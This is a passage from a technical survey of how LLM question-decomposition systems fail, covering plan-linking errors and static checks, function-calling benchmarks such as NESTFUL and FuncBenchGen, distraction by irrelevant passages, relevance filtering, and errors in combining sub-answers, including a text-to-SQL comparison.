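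A plan can also follow all the rules and still be wrong. Suppose Apple is worth $3 trillion and Microsoft $2 trillion. Dividing Apple's value by Microsoft's gives 1.5, so Microsoft has to grow by just over 50% to overtake Apple. If the plan swaps the references $1 and $2, the result is 0.67, which suggests that Microsoft is already ahead. Both versions refer to finished tasks and divide one number by another, so the fetching unit treats them alike.

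Longer plans offer more chances for this kind of error. One example plan is for the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers. Tasks 1 to 5 each propose a next move, tasks 6 to 10 rate those proposals, and task 11 picks the best. Task 11 receives a list of the five proposals and a list of the five ratings, and only their order shows which rating belongs to which proposal. If the planner wrote $8 before $7, two proposals would swap ratings without any visible error.

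The program that replaces references with earlier results can also insert the wrong value. If it searches for the text "$1", it will also match the start of "$10" and could insert the first result followed by a stray zero. In the Game of 24 examples, each revised plan restarts its numbering at $1, so a program that kept old results under their old numbers could insert an outdated value.

Kim and colleagues report very few planner failures on their own set of 113 questions, which combine searches with arithmetic. The plans were fairly small, with two to five tasks that could run in parallel. The result shows that a capable model can link the steps of a short plan correctly, but it is weaker evidence about plans with dozens of steps.

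### What a program can check in advance

Because placeholders have a fixed format, a program can inspect a plan's links before it makes any call to answer a sub-question.

| Fault | Can a program catch it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Unknown name | Yes, by comparing each placeholder with the list of steps |
| Reference to a later step, or a cycle | Yes, by checking the order of the steps |
| Wrong number of inputs | Yes, if each step declares how many it needs |
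| Wrong type, such as a list instead of one item | Only if steps declare the types of their inputs and outputs |
| Outdated value | Partly, by forbidding a plan to reuse a name |
| Dependency left out | Only if the step declares that it needs the input |
| Two inputs of the same type swapped | No |
| Link to the wrong earlier step, with the same type of output | No |

A cycle is a loop of dependencies. For example, if step 2 needs the answer to step 3 and step 3 needs the answer to step 2, neither step can start.

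*Agentic DAG-Orchestrated Planner Framework for Multi-Modal, Multi-Hop Question Answering* (D B, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2026) gives a full checking procedure for A.DOT, a system that answers questions from a combination of database tables and documents. A reference such as $var_2.document_id refers to the document_id column in the result of sub-question 2. The checker reports an unknown variable if the sub-question number in a reference is higher than the total, and an unknown column if neither the database nor the earlier result contains that column. It then builds a graph with one link per reference and searches it for cycles.

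One of A.DOT's plans shows what such a check would miss. The question asks for the birth year of an athlete in an event with 70 competitors from 39 countries. The first sub-question finds the document about the event, the second uses it to find the athlete in a table, and the third looks up the birth year in the document given by $var_2.document_id. If the planner had written $var_1.document_id in the last sub-question instead, the variable and the column would both exist and the graph would have no cycle, but the system would look for the athlete's birth year in the document about the event.

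Other systems add stricter rules. *PlanCompiler* (2026) checks the output type of each step against the input type of the next, though a step can turn this check off by declaring the type "any". It also allows each step after the first only one input, so inputs cannot be swapped, but a plan cannot compare two separate sub-answers either. *SPA* (2026) requires a plan to give each name a value only once along any path, and to do so before using the name, so a name cannot have both an old and a new value. *SPA* also ends the query without attempting a repair when a tool fails or a value does not fit.

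Type checks are less useful for question answering than for ordinary software because most sub-answers are text. "Germany", "Berlin" and "52.52" are all valid strings. If a plan declared narrower types, such as country, city and latitude, a program could stop a list of countries from reaching a step that needs latitudes. But the type check would not catch the error if a step that needs Amsterdam's latitude received Berlin's.

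*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a further check while the plan runs. Each step has a contract describing the output it must produce, and a missing dependency is supposed to show up as a contract violation. This works only if the contract is specific enough. If step 4 of the running example lacks its lists and returns "Iceland", the output satisfies a contract that requires one country, but would violate a contract that requires one of the countries in {answer_1}.

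The faults that programs catch most often can be rather trivial. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) checked 141 plans for industrial maintenance tasks from each of five models. A valid plan had to number its steps correctly, use only known agents, and make each step depend only on earlier ones. The share of valid plans ranged from 2.1% to 97.9% across the models. The most frequent faults were lists of different lengths, unknown agent names and gaps in the numbering. When the program sent the errors back to the planner to correct, the share of valid plans rose from 69.5% to 100% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only from 2.1% to 17.0% for GPT-OSS1. These figures measure only whether a program could run the plans, so a valid plan may still link the wrong steps.

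Stopping every plan that fails a check can lower accuracy. D B and colleagues tested versions of A.DOT on 500 questions. The full system, which repairs faulty plans, answered 71.8% correctly. A version with the checker but no repair answered 60.0% correctly, and a version with neither answered 67.9%. About 8% of the questions seem to have had plans that failed the check but would still have led to the right answer. One reason may be that the checker also rejects plans for faults that need not affect the answer, such as a missing description of a result.

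### Nested function calls

Most of the evidence on how well models link steps comes from experiments on function calling. A function is a small program with named inputs, and functions are nested when the output of one becomes an input of another. Plans of sub-questions have the same structure, but their inputs are usually words instead of numbers.

Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, collected 1,861 problems of this kind, of which 1,415 come from mathematical word problems and the rest from programming. The model has to write the whole sequence of calls, give each call a label, and use references such as $var_1.result$ to pass results on. One problem asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The correct sequence is:

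1. Find the area of the square, 11.56 (var_0).
2. Divide var_0 by 2 to get 5.78 (var_1).
3. Divide var_1 by π to get 1.84 (var_2).
4. Take the square root of var_2 to get 1.36 feet.

If the last call refers to var_1 instead of var_2, it returns 2.40. The reference is valid and 2.40 is a plausible length, but the circle would no longer fit on the poster.

The best models that Basu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, reached the correct final result 60% of the time when the prompt included three solved examples. They matched the gold sequence of calls exactly only 28% and 29% of the time, partly because some problems have more than one valid solution. Common errors included failing to assign labels and passing the wrong label or output field to a later call. The leading models succeeded about 75% of the time with a single dependency, but much less often with two or more. They also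 did worse when one call needed the results of two others than when each call needed only one.

Results from 2026 suggest that small models are better at choosing functions than at setting their parameters. In tests by Popescu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 0.979 out of 1 for choosing the right functions and 0.774 for their parameters. It matched the full reference sequence in 24.6% of cases and reached the right result in 34.5%. Fine-tuning helped Ouro-2.6B, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing each word. It reached the right result in 37.1% of cases, slightly more often than the larger Qwen model.

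### FuncBenchGen

NESTFUL's tasks come from public datasets, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Its functions also have meaningful names, which can help a model guess the right order to call them in. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, avoided both problems with FuncBenchGen, a program that generates new tasks for each test.

Each task is a graph whose nodes are functions and whose links are dependencies. A function takes one or more variables as input and outputs one variable. Every variable has a random three-digit value, such as 731. The model receives the values of some variables and has to find the value of a target variable by calling functions in the right order.

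The model receives a list of functions, not the graph. Each function has a made-up name, such as func_yep, and a type and subtype for each input and output. Two functions are linked if one's output has the same type and subtype as the other's input. A function returns the correct number only if the model supplies exactly the right inputs. Otherwise, by design, it returns a random wrong number without an error message.

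Maekawa and colleagues varied three properties of the tasks. Each task needed 5, 10 or 20 functions. The longest chain of dependencies could be as short as one link or run through all the needed functions. The list could also contain 10, 20 or 40 functions that the task did not need, some of which accepted values from the needed ones. Each combination had five random graphs. The table gives the seven models' success rates and the two main kinds of faulty function call.

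| Model | Success, 5 functions | Success, 10 functions | Success, 20 functions | Faulty calls: value not yet known | Faulty calls: incorrect value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% | 69.1% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% | 81.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 73.2% | 26.8% |
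| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 74.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 33.2% |

"Value not yet known" means that the model called a function before it had obtained one of the inputs. It had to fill the slot with some number, which hid the undefined reference. "Incorrect value" means that the variable already had a value but the model passed the wrong number. Many of these errors are probably misrouted inputs. In others, the model may have passed on a false value unchanged, since an earlier faulty call would have returned a random number. The models nearly always wrote calls in the correct form. Calls to nonexistent functions, or with the wrong number of inputs, made up at most 2.6% of any model's errors.

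The percentages are of faulty calls, and one failed run can contain many of them. A model that skips a function early may make several later calls without the value they need, so the percentages do not show which error came first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, it usually stopped after one or two calls, so it made 235 faulty calls, compared with 6,054 for GPT-5.

Longer dependency chains made failure much more likely. With ten needed functions, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when the longest chain had one link, but less than 30% when it had four to eight. Unneeded functions did the most harm when they could take values from the needed ones. The unneeded functions' outputs give the model more numbers to confuse.

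Two failed runs by GPT-5 show how the errors arise. In one, the model needed the outputs of func_puf, func_eni and func_hoj for its ninth call. It had already obtained all three, including func_hoj's in the fifth call. In the seventh and eighth calls, it ran func_pbb and func_ped, which the task did not need. The ninth call then used the right values from func_puf and func_eni, but used func_pbb's output instead of func_hoj's. This is a misrouted input because the correct value was available and the model passed a more recent one.

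In the other run, GPT-5 never called func_rgy and func_sqo, two functions that the task required. It still tried the final function in its fifth and ninth calls, using values from func_qcu and func_otq. The right inputs did not exist, so the model substituted numbers that belonged elsewhere. As a result, an undefined reference in the plan looks like a misrouted input in the call.

### Restating the known values

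Maekawa and colleagues then had each function return, along with its usual output, a list of all the variables known so far and their values. The list contained no new information, because every value already appeared in the conversation. It also included wrong values from earlier faulty calls.

For tasks that needed five functions, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. The described set-up implies 80 runs per version, so the gain is 15 more successes, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Results with ten functions were similar. Most other models improved too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 improved or declined only slightly.

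The gain suggests that GPT-5 often failed to keep track of values it already had. The list may also help with unknown values, because a variable missing from it clearly still needs a function call. A simple wrapper around the functions can produce the list, though the list makes each reply longer as the task goes on.

These rates may not apply directly to question answering. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. A model also can't tell from a random three-digit number that it is in the wrong place, but it may notice if it receives "France" where it expects a latitude. On the other hand, familiar words make it easier to invent a missing value, because a model can readily guess a European capital but has no basis for guessing a random number.

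In FuncBenchGen, the model itself also copies each value into the next call. In LLMCompiler, the model writes only a name for the value and a program copies the value in, which prevents copying errors. The model can still write the wrong name.

### References written before the results are known

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, let a model write several calls in one reply, where later calls can refer to the results of earlier ones. For example, $1.events[0].id refers to the identifier of the first event that call 1 finds, and $1.events[*].id refers to the identifiers of all the events. With this notation, the model chooses explicitly between one item and a list, but it has to choose before it sees the results. If call 1 finds two meetings with the same title, [0] selects the first.

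One sentence in the prompt told the models that they could use such references. The untrained Qwen3-4B never used them. After training on office tasks that included references, it completed 99.4% of 498 similar tasks using them, and 100% when it made one call at a time and read each result. Small models therefore struggle with references at least partly because the notation is unfamiliar, and training can largely remove this difficulty on familiar kinds of task.

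References can also stand in for values too long to copy into a prompt, much like Ought's pointers. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), a model given only a short identifier for each graph could answer questions about graphs too large to copy.

A model that has to look up a value may fail to use it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested this with a chemistry simulator whose reports can be more than 800,000 characters long. Models either received the report in their prompt, cut to a fixed length, or received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. Over 158 multiple-choice questions, they produced the correct value about equally often in both conditions, but gave it as their answer less often when they had to look it up.

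A.DOT takes a middle course, in which its program stores the full results and passes on only the columns that the next sub-question needs, such as document identifiers. The next step receives a short value directly, but the planner still has to name the right column.

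## Answers judged irrelevant and then used anyway

A model may state that a passage or sub-answer is irrelevant to the question, or that a passage does not contain the answer, and still rely on it in the final answer. This can happen even when every value reaches the right step.

Suppose the running example uses a search engine, and the search for Germany's capital returns two passages. One names Berlin as the capital, and the other describes Bonn as West Germany's capital in the 1950s. The model correctly judges the Bonn passage irrelevant, because the question is about present capitals. In the last call, the model uses Bonn for Germany anyway, which makes Amsterdam appear to be the northernmost capital, and it answers "the Netherlands".

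Two related errors lead to the same wrong answer:

| Error | Relevance verdict | Capital used for Germany | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected and used anyway | Bonn passage irrelevant (right) | Bonn | The Netherlands |
| Irrelevance missed | Bonn passage relevant (wrong) | Bonn | The Netherlands |
| Needed passage discarded | Berlin passage irrelevant (wrong) | None | The Netherlands |

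A more accurate relevance check would keep the model from judging an irrelevant passage relevant or discarding a relevant one. It would not help when the model correctly judges the Bonn passage irrelevant and then uses it anyway.

One can test whether an answer relies on a rejected passage by removing the passage, rerunning the last call several times, and seeing whether the answer changes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran a similar test by inserting mistakes into written reasoning. Matching words between the answer and the passage are weaker evidence, since the model may have learned the same fact in training.

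No published study appears to measure exactly this failure in question decomposition. The closest experiments add irrelevant material to a prompt, have a model choose the relevant item before answering, or compare a judgement that the evidence is insufficient with the model's answer.

### Three possible causes

The simplest explanation is that the program never acts on the verdict. The model writes "not relevant", the program logs this, and the last call receives both passages without the verdict. Careless extraction can have the same effect. If the model replies "The passage mentions Bonn but not the present capital" and the program saves the first city name it finds, the sub-answer becomes "Bonn".

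Another possibility is that the passage distracts the model in the last call, even though the prompt labels it as irrelevant. The word "Bonn" next to "Germany" and "capital" can make the model more likely to answer Bonn.

The model may also use a rejected answer because it must answer and has nothing better. If the search returns only the Bonn passage and the prompt requires a capital for every country, the model may note that the passage is out of date and then write "Bonn". A capable model would probably remember Berlin, so this cause is more likely with obscure facts or private documents.

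Changing the system in different ways could separate the three causes:

| Change | If nothing acts on the verdict | If the passage distracts the model | If the model has nothing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the verdict to the last call | Error disappears | Error may remain | Error may remain |
| Allow the reply "unknown" | Error remains | Error remains | Model replies "unknown" |
| Supply a clear passage on Berlin | Error may remain | Error may remain | Error disappears |
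| Remove the Bonn passage | Error disappears | Error disappears | Model guesses or uses its memory |

### How much harm irrelevant text does

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, started with 100 school mathematics problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one irrelevant sentence to each problem, in many variations, and tested a sample of 4,000. They also tried telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". The results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, were:

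| Method | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | Sentence and instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% |
| Least-to-most prompting | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% |

In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. An irrelevant sentence added to the problem says that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model's first sub-question became how much Maria spends on soap every 10 months, and its final answer was $960. The irrelevant number changed the decomposition before the model answered any sub-question. Added sentences did more harm when they were on the same topic as the problem. With chain of thought, accuracy was 63.1% with on-topic sentences and 80.7% with off-topic ones.

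Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, had their main model, Llama-2-13B, write and answer sub-questions. The program used a search engine to find a passage for each one. Replacing these passages with random ones lowered scores by more than 10 points on average across five datasets. On two of the datasets, the model scored lower with even the top Google result than with no passage.

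Yoran and colleagues also examined where errors arose when the search returned low-ranked results. On questions with explicit steps, such as where somebody's father died, 68% of the errors were in sub-answers. On questions with implicit steps, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could lift a rhinoceros, 77% were in the sub-questions. On simple factual questions, the wrong answer named something from the passage in 77% of errors with low-ranked passages, but only 37% with random ones. Random text can therefore cause an error without supplying the wrong answer, which makes the error hard to trace to the passage.

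Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, a set of mathematics problems that tests whether models use irrelevant quantities in their solutions. A program sets the calculations that lead to the answer, adds irrelevant quantities, and writes everything as sentences in mixed order. A checker then compares the model's working with the required calculations.

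When five-step problems contained one irrelevant addition, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of solutions, but with fifteen additions this fell to 19%. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. The share of solutions that used only the required quantities also fell. The models did badly even though the prompt contained five solved examples and a background section listing the relevant dependencies. The accuracy of the final answers fell less than the accuracy of the working.

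More recent reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, also have this weakness. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models on eleven datasets in *Lost in the Noise*. On one dataset, MuSiQue, where each question combines two to four facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with clean prompts, 85.0% with a random document added, and 37.4% with added text that was written to look like useful evidence but didn't help. In the same conditions, gpt-oss-120b scored 85.0%, 74.0% and 64.3%.

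Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools and several steps to work in. With these additions, the models did better than the plain model on clean prompts but worse when the prompt contained irrelevant text. Lee and colleagues suggest that conclusions drawn from irrelevant text are carried into later steps, where the model treats them as evidence. A chain of sub-questions could spread an error in the same way, because later calls receive only the sub-answer, not the doubtful passage it came from.

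*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that newer and larger models generally disregarded irrelevant facts in simple everyday inferences, though with notable exceptions. For example, if the heavy blocks are on the table, then a particular heavy block is there too, whatever its colour. The models in all these studies are older than the best current ones, which may be harder to distract.

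None of these experiments asked the model to judge whether an item was relevant, so they can't show whether it failed to notice that the item was irrelevant or rejected it and used it anyway. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that evidence from an entirely different field distracted models less than irrelevant evidence from the same field. Models may recognise more easily that evidence from a different field is irrelevant, or such evidence may interfere less even when they don't recognise that it is irrelevant.

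### Choosing the right item and still being distracted

The closest experiment to this failure uses images. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with one image that contained the answer and up to five that did not. In a two-stage version, the model first chose the relevant image, then answered from a prompt that still included all the images and identified the one it had chosen.

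With five irrelevant images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy was still 13.1 points lower than with the relevant image alone. The different ways of pointing out or isolating the relevant image recovered the following shares of that loss:

| What the model received when answering | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| All images, with its own choice stated | 11% |
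| All images, with its own choice stated (correct choices only) | 25% |
| All images, with the correct one identified by the researchers | 18% |
| Only the image it had chosen (correct choices only) | 100% |

This is good evidence that the other images distracted the model. The answering prompt included the model's choice and the relevant image, so the model had the information it needed. Yet most of the loss remained until the researchers removed the other images.

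Added input length explains only a small part of the harm from irrelevant images. Across the three models in the study, five irrelevant images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, while five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking the flow of information from the irrelevant images to the text in some of the middle layers corrected 47% of the errors they had caused and made only 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

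Huynh and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong image from being distracted after choosing the right one. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes finding the wrong section of a paper from taking the wrong answer from the right section. Huynh and colleagues' result does not transfer directly to text, because their models were fairly small and choosing one image only implies rejecting the others, which is weaker than stating that each is irrelevant.

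Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for a similar effect inside models that read text. One of their examples asks the model to complete "The capital of Germany is". They placed different sentences before it and measured the change in the model's score for "Berlin":

| Sentence placed before the question | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
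| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The model turns these scores into probabilities. When the score for "Berlin" falls by 1.1, its odds against any word whose score stays the same drop to about a third of what they were. The sentence about computers therefore weakens the right answer even though it contains no competing one.

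Kukreja and colleagues traced this to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. The heads that locate possible answers mostly did not attend to the irrelevant sentence. Other heads did, and they then passed on less supporting information from the question. Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and four models, and largely preserved the benefit of useful passages. The models did not state whether the text was relevant, but the result makes it plausible that a model can recognise a passage as irrelevant and still answer worse because of it.

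### Answering when the evidence is missing

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, compared judgements about evidence with models' answers. They call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples, so the team used the model to label a larger set of questions, then looked at how four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered them.

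When the context was insufficient, all four models often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Supplying search results also made them decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without search results and 18.6% with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. Part of this change is desirable, because the search results often contained the answer.

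For Gemini, this comes close to a model rejecting the evidence and answering anyway. However, the answering call never received the sufficiency judgement, which is enough to explain the mismatch. Evidence can also be relevant but insufficient, such as a list of the six founding members in the running example.

*The Distracting Effect* (2025) measures how strongly an irrelevant passage tempts a model to answer. The model can reply with an answer or with "NO-RESPONSE", and the score for passage p and question q is

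DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model has a 30% chance of declining to answer after it reads the Bonn passage, the score is 0.7. The score alone does not show whether the model failed to judge the passage irrelevant or judged it irrelevant and answered anyway.

Allowing a model to decline probably solves only part of the problem. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites experiments by Setiawan in which telling small models to decline worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading, and the paper's own results agree. This pattern would be expected if models err when evidence is missing mainly because they are under pressure to answer, but err when it is misleading because it distracts them or they fail to notice that it is irrelevant.

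A model can also correctly judge that it lacks the information to answer a question, then keep trying to answer it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked a necessary fact. The models often identified the problem early but kept returning to the question and guessing what the user meant. Their replies were two to four times as long as those to well-defined questions. In such a reply, the model may state that "the passage does not give the capital" among many other remarks, then use its last guess as the sub-answer.

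### Removing rejected items or only marking them

A hard filter removes the items that the model rejects, so the last call can't use them. The model must give its verdict in a form that a program can read. *Towards Adaptive Memory-Based Optimization for Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) prints a prompt that makes the model return either "useful" or "useless" in a fixed field, so the program can drop the passages marked useless.

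The drawback is that if the system wrongly rejects a relevant passage, it can't use that passage later. For illustration, suppose a system gets one passage for each of 100 questions and judges relevance correctly 90% of the time. It answers correctly 90% of the time with a relevant passage, 55% with no passage, and 40% with an irrelevant one.

| Passages | Correct answers without a filter | Correct answers with a hard filter |
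|---|---|---|
| 60 relevant, 40 irrelevant | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| 90 relevant, 10 irrelevant | 85.0 | 83.2 |

In the first case, the filter removes 36 irrelevant passages and gains 0.15 correct answers for each, or 5.4 in total. It also removes six relevant passages and loses 0.35 for each, or 2.1 in total, for a net gain of 3.3. The second case has few irrelevant passages to remove, so the filter loses more correct answers than it gains. The filter helps only when fewer than about 79% of the passages are relevant, so a better search engine can make a useful filter harmful.

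Yoran and colleagues used a small separate model to check whether the retrieved text supported each sub-answer and the final answer. If it did not, the system used the answer that Llama-2-13B had given without search. This prevented search results from lowering accuracy, but gave up some of the improvement on datasets where search helped. The researchers then examined cases where the checking model would have rejected a passage that had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the checking model was wrong because the passage did support the answer.

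Other rejected passages can help without containing the answer. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's top completions for "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the top completions shifted to words such as "Spanish". Joren and colleagues also found that leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context, partly because they had learned the answer in training or could fill a gap in the context. Declining all such questions would lose those correct answers.

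The relevance check has the model label a passage "useful" or "useless" depending on whether it contains a clear and unambiguous answer to the question, so the result also depends on which question the program inserts. In the running example, the list of founding members is useful for the first sub-question, but the model should reject it if given the original question, since the list does not name the northernmost capital. The model should therefore judge a passage against the sub-question it was retrieved for, with the original question available to settle ambiguities.

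When a model is asked directly whether a text contains enough information to answer a question, its judgement is less reliable if the question needs inference. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) addresses these errors by asking the model several times what information is missing, combining its suggestions into one claim, and checking that claim against the text. If the model first rejects the Berlin passage because it "does not give Germany's capital", the check can show that the passage does give it.

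A soft filter keeps doubtful items but marks them, gives them less weight or tells the model to be careful. This reduces the harm from wrongly judging an item irrelevant, but irrelevant items can still distract the model. Shi and colleagues found that, with chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to ignore irrelevant information recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues found even less benefit from prompting when they added misleading text to Qwen3-4B's input. Changing the prompt raised the model's average score from 24.6 to 25.0, while training that rewarded it for identifying helpful information as well as for correct answers raised the score to 33.4.

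Joren and colleagues use a simple statistical model to combine the sufficiency judgement with the answering model's confidence, and their system declines to answer when the combined score is too low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. *TRACE* instead postpones the decision by holding doubtful passages until the end of the search.

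Sub-answers are harder to remove than passages because later steps may depend on them. If the program deletes {answer_2} after the model rejects it, step 3 has an undefined reference. The program then has to ask the sub-question again, revise the plan or stop. If it keeps both an old and a new sub-answer, the last call may have to deal with a contradiction.

### Sub-answers that no later step uses

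Conversely, an unused sub-answer can indicate that its sub-question was irrelevant. In *Text Modular Networks*, Khot and colleagues treat a sub-answer as unused if none of its words appear in a later sub-question or the final answer. When selecting plans for training, they keep a plan only if it has no unused sub-answers and stays within limits on how many words it adds to the original question or leaves out.

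If the running example includes the surplus question about West Germany's capital in the 1950s, the answer to that question is "Bonn". If no later sub-question mentions Bonn and the final answer is "Germany", the count is one, and the plan would not enter the training set.

Khot and colleagues do not use this count of unused sub-answers to guide the search for a plan when answering a question. Their search can discard a partial plan early only if the plan's score can't improve later. But the count can fall as the plan grows, because a sub-answer that looks unused after two steps may be needed in the third.

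The same word comparison could help detect rejected answers that the system used anyway. If the model has rejected "Bonn" and a later step asks for the latitude of Bonn, a program can flag the conflict. The check would miss cases where the last call uses Bonn without naming it, since "the Netherlands" shares no word with "Bonn". It can also raise false alarms. "Luxembourg" names both a founding member and a capital, so a later step may use the word legitimately even after the model has rejected a passage about the city.

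## Errors in combining correct sub-answers

An aggregation failure occurs when the sub-answers are adequate but the final answer is wrong. Sub-answers are adequate if a careful reader could work out the right answer from them and the original question. In the running example, the last call may receive the six founders, their capitals and the latitudes, all correct, and still not return "Germany".

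*AgentHop* (2026), a test built on scientific papers that cite one another, suggests how much less often models can answer correctly when they have to combine information. MiniMax-M2.7 and Kimi-K2.5 found the papers they needed about as often as comparable models. But they turned those papers into a correct answer less often when they had to combine two papers instead of using one. The drop was 17 points for MiniMax-M2.7 and 11 for Kimi-K2.5.

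### Forms of the failure

The table shows five forms of this error in the running example. In the first two rows, the model has also looked up the capitals of all 27 current members.

| Form | What the last call receives | What the model does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the wrong order | The six founders, and 27 capitals with latitudes | Picks the northernmost capital, Helsinki, then checks whether Finland is a founder | "None of them" |
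| Condition lost | The same | Ignores the list of founders | Finland |
| Contradiction settled badly | The founders and their capitals, with both Berlin and Bonn for Germany | Keeps Bonn | The Netherlands |
| Sub-answer left out | The founders, capitals and latitudes | Overlooks Germany | The Netherlands |
| Wrong type of answer | "Berlin" as the northernmost capital | Copies it | Berlin |

When two sub-answers contradict each other, at least one is usually wrong or answers a slightly different question. The sub-answers can still be adequate together, as they are here, because the question is in the present tense, which favours Berlin.

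A sixth form, double counting, can occur only when the question is about a number. For example, a question might ask how many founding members have a capital north of 50°. The correct answer is three (Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands). A plan might ask separately about the Benelux countries and about the founders with a sea coast, which together cover all six. The correct replies are "Belgium and the Netherlands" and "Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands". If the last call adds two and three, it counts Belgium and the Netherlands twice and gives five as the final answer.

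*NovelHopQA* (2025), a test of questions about long stories, includes a question that needed evidence from four places. The model gave the first three sub-answers but omitted the fourth, an overheating coil. In another case, the model followed a chain of events about a group of knights but confused Sir Galahad with Sir Percival in the last step.

### A controlled test on database questions

*Rethinking Decomposition* compares splitting with direct answering on questions put to databases. The model has to turn each question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. With direct answering, one call writes the whole query. With splitting, the process has more stages:

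1. A manager model decides whether to split the question.
2. If it does, a decomposer writes sub-questions and the links between them.
3. Solvers write one SQL query for each sub-question.
4. A composer merges these queries into a single query, which the program runs.

Under selective splitting, the manager splits only questions that need two or more distinct stages of computation. Under forced splitting, it splits by default and leaves only trivial lookups whole. The database descriptions, main prompts and procedure for repairing faulty queries were the same throughout. The comparison slightly favoured splitting, which had extra checks on the meaning of queries. In some runs, a second, usually stronger model also rewrote merged queries that failed a check.

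Most of the questions concern a US government database of bridges, with about 1.2 million rows in six tables. Experts wrote 100 questions for it, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. Another 62 questions concern schools in California and a financial database. The table gives strict accuracy, the percentage of queries whose results have the same column names as the gold query's results and numbers within 1% of them.

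| Questions | Model | Direct | Selective | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges (100) | GPT-4o | 90 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridges (100) | GPT-4.1 | 83 | 80 | 76 |
| Bridges (100) | GPT-4.1 mini | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| Bridges (100) | GPT-4o mini | 82 | 79 | 73 |
| Schools (30) | Claude Sonnet | 50.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Schools (30) | Claude Haiku | 36.7 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Finance (32) | Claude Sonnet | 62.5 | 50.0 | 53.1 |
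| Finance (32) | Claude Haiku | 46.9 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Splitting never beat direct answering in these runs, but the samples are small and the study found no statistically significant difference. With GPT-4.1 mini, forced splitting corrected five of direct answering's wrong answers and replaced six of its right answers with wrong ones. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy ran from −7.5 to +5.5 points, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. Even GPT-4o's fall from 90% to 85% could not have reached significance at the 5% level, because the lowest p-value the exact test could give, if splitting spoiled five answers and corrected none, is 0.0625.

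The increase in time is clearer. With GPT-4.1 mini, a question took an average of 6.1 seconds with direct answering, 12.8 seconds with selective splitting and 20.3 seconds with forced splitting.

Some of the lost accuracy was due only to the format of the answers. For a question about which states have older bridges than the national average, the composer added a column of state codes, and the strict comparison marked the result wrong. A looser comparison matched columns by their values and allowed numbers to differ by 5%. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 83% to 89% with direct answering and from 76% to 87% with forced splitting, narrowing the gap from 7 points to 2. GPT-4o's gap hardly changed, with 91% for direct answering and 87% for both kinds of splitting.

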